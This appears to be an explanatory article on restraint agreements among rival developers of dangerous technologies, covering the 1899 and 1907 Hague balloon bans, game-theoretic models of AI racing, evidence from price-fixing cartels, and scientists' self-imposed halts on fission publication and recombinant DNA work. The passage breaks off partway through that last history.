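# Restraint agreements among rival developers of dangerous technologies

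## What is a restraint agreement between rivals?

A restraint agreement is a formal or informal agreement in which rivals each limit, slow or stop work on a technology on condition that the others do too. The rivals may be governments, companies or scientists in competing laboratories. Governments have made such agreements about nuclear arms, ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases, and each was hard to reach, as Gan (2026) notes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on what a pause in advanced AI would need.

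The condition is the most important part of that definition. At the first Hague peace conference in 1899, delegates from twenty-six governments discussed a ban on submarine torpedo boats. *The Two Hague Conferences* (Hull, 1908) records that Britain, Germany, Russia, Japan, Italy and Denmark were ready to vote for the ban, but only if everyone else did. France and Austria-Hungary wanted the boats for coastal defence, and several smaller states thought them the right weapon for weak countries. The ban therefore failed, and the six governments that had been willing to give up the boats remained free to use them.

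### The parts of an agreement

Analyzing a restraint agreement means identifying the parties, what they have limited and for how long, who checks compliance, what happens to a party that cheats, and how a party may leave. Many real agreements don't specify all of these.

A restraint agreement can limit research, testing, quantity, sale or use. Limits on use are the easiest to write. Limits on research or new designs are harder because someone has to define what counts as new. Russia met this problem in 1899 when it proposed halting "new kinds of firearms" for a few years. A French admiral answered that a new type of cannon was only an old type after gradual improvement, and a Japanese captain asked whether a gun already invented but not yet in service would count. The Russian delegate then proposed exact calibres and barrel lengths instead, and the conference left those to the governments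 for further study.

The same difficulty arises with AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a treaty that would let companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep running their existing models for customers but bar them from research towards more capable ones. The paper leaves open where forbidden research begins. A cap on quantity avoids some of this difficulty. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a rogue AI system causes hundreds of deaths, and governments respond by capping the size of training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. They could set the cap to slow AI development mildly, stop it entirely, or do anything in between.

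A moratorium is a temporary halt. It may end on a fixed date or when a condition is met, though the parties may disagree about whether the condition has been met. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses a condition. Its limits would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and someone would have to judge when that was the case.

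The parties may check compliance themselves, assign the job to a technical body that some of them staff together (one option in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*), or have no checks at all. Consequences for a violator range from embarrassment to much stronger measures. Under the 2025 draft treaty, members could escalate as far as disrupting the offending project. The notice period in an exit clause determines how much warning the other parties get before a rival resumes work.

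### Four things that look similar

Unilateral restraint does not depend on what anyone else does. In September 2026, for example, as the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators employee-like access (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

Regulation from outside does not depend on promises between the rivals. One example is Senator Bernie Sanders's push to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, which Berkowitz (2026) mentions in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Export controls restrict foreign buyers but not domestic ones. The American rules of October 2022 cut Chinese buyers off from the most advanced AI chips but did not limit purchases by American developers.

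A cartel is the hardest arrangement to distinguish from a restraint agreement, because it can have all the same parts. The oil producers in OPEC set quotas, watch each other's output and complain about members who pump too much, all to get a better price. The two differ in purpose, since a restraint agreement is meant to spare people a danger, while a cartel is meant to take money from its customers. But purposes can't be observed directly, and both can be present at once, because a limit that makes a technology safer may also protect the firms already ahead. The Chinese state-run *Global Times*, in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), attributed the September appeals to a wish to keep market dominance. Courts have their own tests for telling the two apart.

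### Cheating and the clock

Defection means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. Verification is how each party learns whether the others are complying. It is rarely instant, and the time between a defection and its discovery is called the detection lag. An outsider is a capable developer that has not joined the agreement. It cannot defect because it has promised nothing, but it gains whenever the members slow down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its own scheme faces both dangers, since some countries could stay out and secret state-backed projects could exist inside countries that join. It also acknowledges that it is hard to predict how well the safeguards would work.

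A lead is how far one developer is ahead of the next, measured in months of progress. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, that Chinese models have lagged the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. The lead determines how much restraint a developer can exercise while a serious rival outside the agreement keeps going. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects "will pull ahead" (quoted in Berkowitz).

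Breakout means resuming the activity an agreement limits so quickly that rivals have too little time to respond. Whether it can work depends roughly on the leader's head start minus the time it takes to detect cheating. Suppose two rivals agree to stop when the follower is seven months behind, but the follower secretly continues at its old speed and catches up after seven months. If the leader detects this after three months, it has four months left to restart or retaliate, but if detection takes eight months, the follower will already have overtaken it.

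Gan's model adds two opposing effects to the subtraction. A follower gains some of its speed by picking up what the leader has already found, and there is less to pick up as the gap closes, so a paused leader stays ahead for longer than the raw lead suggests. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later catches up sooner, leaving less time to respond. In one worked example, both sides have reason to cooperate only until month 18.9. That exact figure depends on the example's assumptions and is less believable than the direction of the result.

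### The balloon ban of 1899

The 1899 Hague conference banned the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons, though it reached no agreement on torpedo boats. The International Committee of the Red Cross keeps the full text of the ban, about a page long, online as *Declaration (IV,1)* of 1899. A second conference renewed the ban in 1907 with a new term and few other changes. Higgins (1909) prints both versions in *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*. The Dutch government, as depositary, keeps the lists of which states joined the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* of 1899 and the *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* of 1907.

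| Part | 1899 declaration | 1907 renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 25 governments signed and 23 ratified | 27 of the 44 governments present signed; Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify |
| What it limited | Use only: dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons or by similar new methods, in wars between parties | The same |
| Duration | Five years, to 4 September 1905 | Until the close of a third peace conference |
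| Checking | None | None |
| Penalty | None | None |
| Leaving | One year's written notice; the ban also lapses if a non-party joins the war | The same |

The five-year term was a late change. A subcommission had voted almost unanimously to ban bombing from balloons permanently, but a week later Captain Crozier, an American delegate, asked for a five-year limit. Crozier argued that the balloons of 1899 could not be steered and that their explosives would fall "like useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike, but that a better machine might one day decide a battle by striking at the critical point. (Higgins wrongly reports that Crozier pressed for a permanent ban.) Russia tried to get a ten-year term and failed. Holls (1900), in *The Peace Conference at The Hague*, explains the short term as preserving "liberty of action" while invention advanced, and reports that no great power except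 Russia would accept limits on improvements that made its forces more effective. The powers had temporarily given up something that none of them could yet do well. Even so, Britain spoke for the five-year version and then did not sign it, and China ratified it with less than ten months left to run.

Airships had improved by 1907, when the second Hague conference met. During the conference, news arrived that a German airship had flown at thirty miles an hour and that the French prime minister and war minister had spent two hours over Paris in another, *La Patrie*. Belgium proposed renewing the ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Lord Reay, for Britain, pleaded that land and sea gave nations enough room to fight in. The French delegate, Renault, refused to give up the advantage of new discoveries and argued that blowing up an arsenal was as lawful from a balloon as with a cannon. Germany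 had offered to vote yes if everyone else did, but voted no. The renewal passed by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, but France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign.

Ted Richard, an American military lawyer, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) that France was then the leading air power, while Britain and the United States had almost no air power. So the states that signed were roughly those with little to give up. Japan's delegates gave a reason for abstaining that would also fit many later refusals. They saw little use in binding Japan towards some powers when it would have to keep perfecting air warfare because of the others.

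Bombing from aeroplanes began four years later. Italy went to war with the Ottoman Empire over Libya in September 1911 and shipped all nine of its army's aircraft to Tripoli, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The World's First Warplane*. On 1 November Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti flew one over a Turkish camp and threw out grenades (three, according to *World's first aerial bomb is dropped over Libya* (2024)). The following March a newspaper reported that an Italian airship had bombed a street in a town near Tripoli and killed four civilians.

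None of this violated the declaration. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey* (1912), an editorial in the *American Journal of International Law*, found that neither side was bound by either ban. The first had expired in 1905. Turkey had signed the second, which applied only between parties, but Italy had not. Both countries were still bound by a separate rule of land warfare they had accepted, which prohibited bombarding undefended towns by any means.

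Inspectors would have made no difference here, because an air force cannot bomb a camp in secret. Penalties would have made no difference either, because no member broke the ban. A more serious weakness was that the ban covered only use. Members could build airships and train crews throughout the five years, so the ban would not have delayed preparations for a breakout. The short term also let France, Germany and Italy leave without announcing it, whereas a permanent ban would have required them to give a year's notice.

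But even if the ban had been permanent, as the subcommission first wanted, Italy would have owed Turkey nothing under it in Libya, because Turkey signed in 1899 but never ratified, according to the depositary's list. Of the parts the ban lacked, membership mattered most. After 1907 the ban did not include most of the states whose aircraft were worth restraining, and its terms released the members as soon as a non-member entered a war. *Aerial-Land and Aerial-Maritime Warfare* (1914) lists seven states that had fought since the second conference, none of which had ratified.

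The 1907 renewal is still formally in force because the third peace conference never met, according to lagen.nu's entry for *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*. According to the Lieber Institute's article, the declaration's terms have never applied in any war. In May 1942 the US War Department announced that it would not observe them.

### Scientists, companies and states

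Governments, companies and scientists can be compared because they face the same basic problem. Each party may gain if the others stop, loses ground if it stops alone, and cannot see everything the others do. A laboratory can break its promise, and a company can undermine an industry's agreement by staying out of it, as Italy stayed out of the balloon ban.

The stakes differ, though. A scientist who waits may lose the credit for a discovery, and a company may lose customers or go under. A government that limits its arms makes what Holls called "a promise to be more or less unready" in a crisis that could decide whether the nation survives. Governments can also enforce an agreement between companies or scientists, replace it with a law, or forbid it. States have no comparable authority over them and have to rely on pressuring each other. So a promise that companies kept when a regulator could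 enforce it is weak evidence that two hostile governments would keep the same promise.

AI has features of both cases. American developers could make an agreement that American law enforces and still face Chinese competitors who are not bound by that law. The companies would then need their own government to negotiate with China's.

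## Why do rivals keep racing when each would rather slow down?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination should be so hard. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has more than one answer, and the remedy depends on which is right.

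### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between racing and holding back, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives their payoffs in arbitrary units, with A's listed first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because it doesn't change the payoffs. Trust doesn't help either, because a developer gains 2 by racing if it is certain its rival will hold back, compared with 1 if its rival races.

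Real developers meet more than once, though, and a developer that cheats today may pay for it later. Call the payoffs T for racing alone, R for mutual restraint and P for mutual racing. Suppose each side holds back until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then races forever (game theorists call this threat a grim trigger). A cheater then gets T for k rounds, where k is the detection lag, and P in every round after that. The discount factor δ is how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. The rounds after detection carry a share δ^k of the total weight, so cheating is worth an average of T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k per round, against R for keeping the agreement. Rearranged, restraint holds if

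δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. δ must be at least 0.5 if the rival notices after one round, and at least the fourth root of 0.5, about 0.84, if the rival takes four rounds to notice.

Most companies are patient enough to meet this condition. If a round is a month, a four-month lag requires a developer to value profits a year away at no less than an eighth of today's, and a year's lag requires at least a half. Cooperation is harder to sustain with more parties. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of research on price-fixing, gives the textbook condition for n firms that share a monopoly profit equally, where a cheat can take all of it for one round before cooperation ends. The condition is δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, so δ must be at least 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten.

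### A prize that ends the game

All of this assumes that there will be later rounds in which to punish cheating. Take a developer with a δ of 0.9 and a rival that needs four rounds to notice cheating. Permanent restraint is worth 30 in total and cheating about 24, so the developer keeps its word. But suppose that four rounds of secret racing would win the contest for good, leaving the cheat with 5 in every round from then on. Cheating is then worth 50. The lag is in effect infinite, so δ^k is zero and no amount of patience can sustain the agreement. In this example, even a 24 percent chance of winning for good before the rival notices makes cheating worth more than restraint.

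The usual argument that AI developers cannot stop is that one who held back could not recover if a rival cheated. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes two versions of it at length. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently, so the temptation to break any arms control agreement would be too strong for it to last. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, compared AI with nuclear weapons in 2026. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and the threat of return fire deters the other side. But if building an AI and "firing" it are the same act, the side that held back cannot retaliate when it discovers the cheating.

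*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the same belief in a decisive prize but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that if superintelligent AI would give one state a decisive military advantage, and states put their own survival first, then a race raises the risks of great-power war, losing control of the AI, and undermining liberal democracy. Racing alone is worth less than the 5 shown in the table if the other side would rather fight than lose. How much the risk of war deters a state from racing depends on whether its rival can detect the project in time.

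### The stag hunt

The risk of disaster can also give a developer reason to hold back. Suppose that whenever anyone races, there is a probability p of an accident in which every developer loses L, including any that didn't race. The payoff from mutual restraint is still 3, but every other payoff falls by pL. Racing alone now yields 5 − pL, so if pL is above 2 (say, a 10 percent chance of losing more than 20), a developer that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. This doesn't require punishment, so it holds even if the prize is decisive, provided the 5 already includes everything the winner would gain.

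Mutual racing also remains stable. Against a rival that races anyway, holding back has a payoff of −pL and racing has a payoff of 1 − pL, because the danger is there in both cases. Game theorists call a game with these two stable outcomes a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. A developer should hold back if it thinks its rival will do the same with a probability of at least 1/(pL − 1). That threshold is 50 percent when pL is 3 and 20 percent when pL is 6. When pL is just above 2, the developer has to be nearly certain that its rival will hold back.

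A danger too small to end the prisoner's dilemma still makes a repeated agreement easier to sustain. If pL is 1 in every round with racing, for example, the right-hand side of the detection formula drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and the δ needed with a four-round lag falls from 0.84 to about 0.71.

Hassabis's answer at the forum fits a stag hunt, as does the position of the six governments that in 1899 would have given up torpedo boats if everyone else had. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would want to keep racing even if all its rivals stopped. But it would still like them to stop, and might say it was willing to stop too in order to encourage them, so such statements are weak evidence of which game the rivals are playing.

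*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how likely disaster must be for the AI race to count as a stag hunt. The payoff is zero if nobody builds the AI. If one side builds it, that side either wins, which is worth W, or loses control, which gives both sides a payoff of −D. Pausing together beats racing alone when the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent, roughly the figure Ash had in mind. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if 99 times as bad, 1 percent. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more.

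The worse it is to lose the race, the riskier it is to hold back first, and so the more trust is needed. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing is, because a player choosing between a joint pause and racing alone loses in neither case. One reader of the essay questioned the ratio itself. Winning might mean control over the resources of the whole reachable universe, and for an individual leader fast progress might mean not dying of old age. Someone who thinks like that could set W at least as high as D, and would then race at risks that horrify everybody else. The essay acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part. The algebra can't show whether people actually find the better outcome, but experiments with groups that face a shared loss can test this.

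### Racing to the precipice

Both games give each side only two choices, but most AI developers would say they are doing something in between, racing while taking some care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models this middle option, and much of the later work builds on it.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care which team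 succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety a little gives a team a slightly better chance of winning, and this gain matters more when enmity (e) is high and less when μ is large. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n. Balancing the two gives a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win and have its own corner-cutting lead to disaster, so each cuts more.

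Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where teams know their own capability and where they know everybody's. Setting μ at 2 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
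| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Halving the enmity reduces the danger in every row that has any, and going from two teams to five increases it greatly, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams gamble, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Surprisingly, the columns show that knowing more about capabilities can increase the danger, which Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is known, the leader cuts safety until the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to chase, so a near tie is the most dangerous position. At low μ and low enmity, though, full disclosure can be safer than private knowledge.

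This is not an argument against inspection, because the knowledge in the model is about how strong rivals are, and the model includes no promises that inspection could check. Each team chooses its safety level once, and no team can respond to the others or stop. Only the winner's precautions matter, all teams dislike each other equally, and enmity is capped at 1, which leaves out rivals who would prefer a disaster to the other's victory. The report mentions agreements that could move teams away from the equilibrium but doesn't model them.

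### What the newer models change

Later work supports the result about the number of teams. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts more of them to speed and raises the risk of disaster. Above a critical number of firms, everyone races even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe caused by somebody else would hit a firm that had dropped out just as hard, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

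Two of their other results are less familiar. If one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down in response, which makes unilateral restraint more useful than it is in the prisoner's dilemma. Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk when the number of firms is below the critical number and raises it when the number is above. In a market with few firms, a cap on computing power could therefore leave fewer resources for safety.

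Rivalry accounts for only part of the pressure to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits that pressure into discounting, the danger a firm creates for others, and the contest for the prize. The model in *Racing to Ruin* allows a rough comparison of firms with and without a close rival. Two firms advance a technology until each decides, irreversibly, to stop, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the leader advances. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the proportional gain from continuing no longer exceeds the risk. With one set of values from the paper's examples, a firm whose rival never advanced would stop at a technology level of about 1.9. Two firms at the same level as each other may continue to about 3.5, where the risk per unit of time is nearly twice as high. So an agreement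 that removed all rivalry would still leave a developer willing to take some risk, possibly more than the public would accept.

Rivals have more reason to keep racing when each is slow to learn that the other has stopped. A firm that stops freezes its own technology, and until its rival notices, the rival keeps gaining on it and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh show that below a certain speed of detection, racing until disaster becomes self-enforcing, even though both firms would have stopped with perfect information. They then let each firm suspect that the other is a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is middling, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible, and when it is high, rational firms very rarely race forever.

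A moderate improvement in detection speed can destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately. With faster detection, each firm loses less by waiting, so it would rather let the other stop first and follow when it detects the stop. Only a larger improvement restores the equilibrium.

Stopping for good is a strong assumption, and the same economists dropped it two months later in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026). The paper studies pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. In the model, two firms can each advance at any speed from zero to one and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below one. Both firms risk losing all future profits whenever the leading firm is above the level that safety has reached, and there is no danger otherwise. A firm's own progress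 raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a number that summarizes how dangerous it is to race starting from the safety line. Permanent joint pacing cannot be an equilibrium if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), and always racing cannot be one if it is above (1 − g)α. Between these cutoffs, both are equilibria, as in the stag hunt. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but a leader that slows down for a rival that never does gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing. This difference of less than 2 percent is enough to keep the race going.

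The simple game has no region like the one above the upper cutoff, because a firm that holds back alone in that game protects nobody. Here the danger depends on the leader's position, so a leader that pauses keeps both firms safe until the follower catches up. If the hazard is high enough, pausing is worthwhile even against a rival that always races.

The detection lag here is the time between building a model internally and releasing it, when rivals can first see what it can do. Between the two cutoffs, pacing holds only if this lag is below a limit. Time is measured so that a firm racing at full speed gains one unit of capability per time unit. Putting a constant hazard and their example's discount rate of 3 into Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a limit of about 0.09 time units when the hazard is 0.6 and about 0.61 when it is 0.9. So pacing can withstand a longer lag when the technology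 is more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company.

This result is compatible with the 2013 finding that information increases danger, because the two models are about different kinds of information. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, whereas prompt detection of violations gives everyone a reason to keep an agreement. An inspector's report on an unreleased AI model could have both effects, and none of these theoretical models determines which would be larger.

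In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development based on their opponent's last move and on who was ahead. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. These results support the idea of reciprocity, but they also suggest that the follower may be harder to keep inside an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy allows for this by having the leader wait while the follower races to draw level, though a government that sees its lead as its security might well refuse to wait.

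The value of a lead depends on how predictable the technology is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) divides the frontrunner's lead by a measure of technological uncertainty. When the two are equal and both sides pause, the frontrunner has a 73 percent chance of winning. Doubling the lead raises that to 88 percent. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so W plays the same role as enmity in the 2013 model.

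Most of these models have only two players. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has two identical players but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be racing too. A model whose only two players are both negotiating cannot include a developer outside the talks. The players in these models also know how the danger grows, the point real developers disagree about most.

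### What cartels show

Price-fixing cartels offer much more evidence than AI does about rivals who agree to hold back while each could gain by cheating. In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that such agreements were bound to fail because members would secretly undercut one another. Levenstein and Suslow checked this against decades of studies and found that many cartels last. In the large samples they surveyed, average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years and was typically about five. Individual cartels varied more widely. Among 42 international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s, a large group lasted only one year, and about twice as many lasted four to six. An aluminium phosphide cartel collapsed within eleven months because one major producer refused to help raise prices, while the De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown.

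Cheating seldom ended cartels, at least in the cases researchers have studied most closely. Across 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries, new entrants were the main cause of breakdown in just over a third. Bargaining problems, such as how to divide the market after conditions had changed, ended about a quarter. The world wars ended 15 percent and legal action a little over 10 percent. Cheating ended three episodes. The larger samples put between 24 and 59 percent under "cheating and disagreement", but that category combines secret violations with open quarrels over shares, so it doesn't show how common secret violations were.

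New entrants were especially damaging to cartels in industries that were easy to enter. American salt producers tried repeatedly in the nineteenth century to fix prices and limit output, sometimes with help from state governments, and each attempt collapsed within a year or two. The risk also grows the longer a cartel lasts, because outsiders attracted by its high prices have more time to enter.

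Successful cartels worked hard to make cheating visible, so the low figure for cheating doesn't mean that members could be trusted. Seven of the 19 industries sold through a joint agency, so members didn't set their own prices. Several European cartels sent their figures for orders, production and sales to Fides, a Swiss company that returned only the totals. Members of the citric acid cartel of the 1990s shared monthly sales figures, and a company that exceeded its quota had to buy citric acid the following year from one that had fallen short.

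Such arrangements seem to work better than the theory's grim trigger. *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, a statistical study of international cartels, found that those with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, and the study concludes that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." This may partly be because cartels already in trouble have more to punish. Still, the finding gives little support to the idea that rivals can rely on threats alone.

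These samples are far from random. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) covers more than 500 American cartels, all of them prosecuted. Other studies depend on cartels that were legal or left good records, and failed attempts to reach an agreement mostly leave no trace. So the five-year average is of little use for estimating whether a new agreement will start, and it can't serve as a forecast for AI.

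The findings about causes probably apply to AI better than the findings about duration. An agreement among AI developers would also need early detection of cheating and some way to adjust its terms when one member's position changed. But a citric acid maker that cheated could give back its extra sales the next year. An AI developer can't give back a discovery, and if the discovery is decisive, there may be no later chance to make up for it. Cheating is also harder to detect in research, which can be done in private, than in sales, which leave invoices and customers, and letting rivals inspect a lab may reveal its secrets. Finally, cartel members could see the benefit of their agreement in each quarter's profits, while the benefit of restraint in AI would be avoiding a disaster, which is harder to observe.

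Outsiders are likely to be a bigger problem for an agreement among AI developers than they were for most cartels. A newcomer to a cartel's market often had to build a plant first, whereas Chinese AI developers already have working facilities. Epoch AI estimated that they were an average of seven months behind the American leaders.

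## When have scientists halted their own experiments?

Scientists have tried several times to hold back work they thought dangerous, mostly without inspectors or penalties. The table lists six attempts since 1939.

| Attempt | Who asked | Who complied | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Leo Szilard and a few other refugee physicists | Several American laboratories, but not the Paris group | A few weeks | Paris published its results |
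| Fission secrecy, 1940 | Gregory Breit, an American physicist | American physicists and journal editors | From June 1940 into the war | Official wartime secrecy replaced it |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Eleven American biologists | Everyone, as far as is known | Seven months | Scientists agreed safety rules |
| Transmissible H5N1 flu, 2012 | 39 flu researchers | The signatories | A year, though they planned 60 days | Several governments set conditions for the work |
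| Human germline editing, 2015 | The organizers of an international summit | All but one known team | Three years to the first known births | No formal end |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | 38 scientists | Some who had been working towards them | Open-ended | Would end on strong evidence of safety |

### Keeping fission secret

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, realized in 1933 that a chain reaction among atoms might release enormous energy. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only within a few countries. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history based on the participants' papers and interviews, reports that leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science and suspected Szilard of wanting to make money from his patents.

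In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more than one new neutron, a bomb might be possible. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris was one of the few that could test this. On 2 February Szilard wrote to warn Joliot that a cable about secrecy might follow. No cable came for weeks, so the Paris group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March it published its finding that splitting uranium did release neutrons.

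Szilard and Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, found the same thing. Fermi had first responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!", but he went along with the majority of his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. On 31 March another refugee physicist, Victor Weisskopf, cabled specific terms to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. The French were the main group that had not yet agreed.

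Joliot refused. His group could hardly believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the group would lose the credit and perhaps the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A press release had also led them to think, wrongly, that an American team had already announced their result. But Joliot accepted the principle, and wrote to Szilard on 19 April that an agreement would have to cover every laboratory able to work on the question.

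Szilard countered that if the Americans kept withholding their papers, they would see Joliot's results but he would not see theirs, so he would have to join them. But George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had to decide, concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the journal printed the papers. On 22 April the Paris group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began supporting research.

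Secrecy succeeded a year later, as Germany was overrunning France. Szilard had already held back his own paper on building a reactor, and he pressed Fermi to keep quiet about a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram asked him to comply. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

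In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published a paper describing a step towards making plutonium, without seeing its connection with fission, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Breit, a member of a National Research Council committee, wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. The committee passed the harmless ones and withheld the rest, which it planned to publish eventually with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

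Breit's system limited only publication. American work on fission continued and led to the bomb. The episode is good evidence that competing scientists can keep a secret from a common enemy, but that asks much less of them than giving up the work. (In 1949 Fermi did go that far, and opposed developing the hydrogen bomb.)

### The recombinant DNA halt of 1974

In the 1970s, biologists stopped some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971, and her instructor telephoned Berg to object. Berg postponed the experiment, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). By 1973 other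 researchers had a much easier way to join DNA, and biologists at a conference that June asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger.

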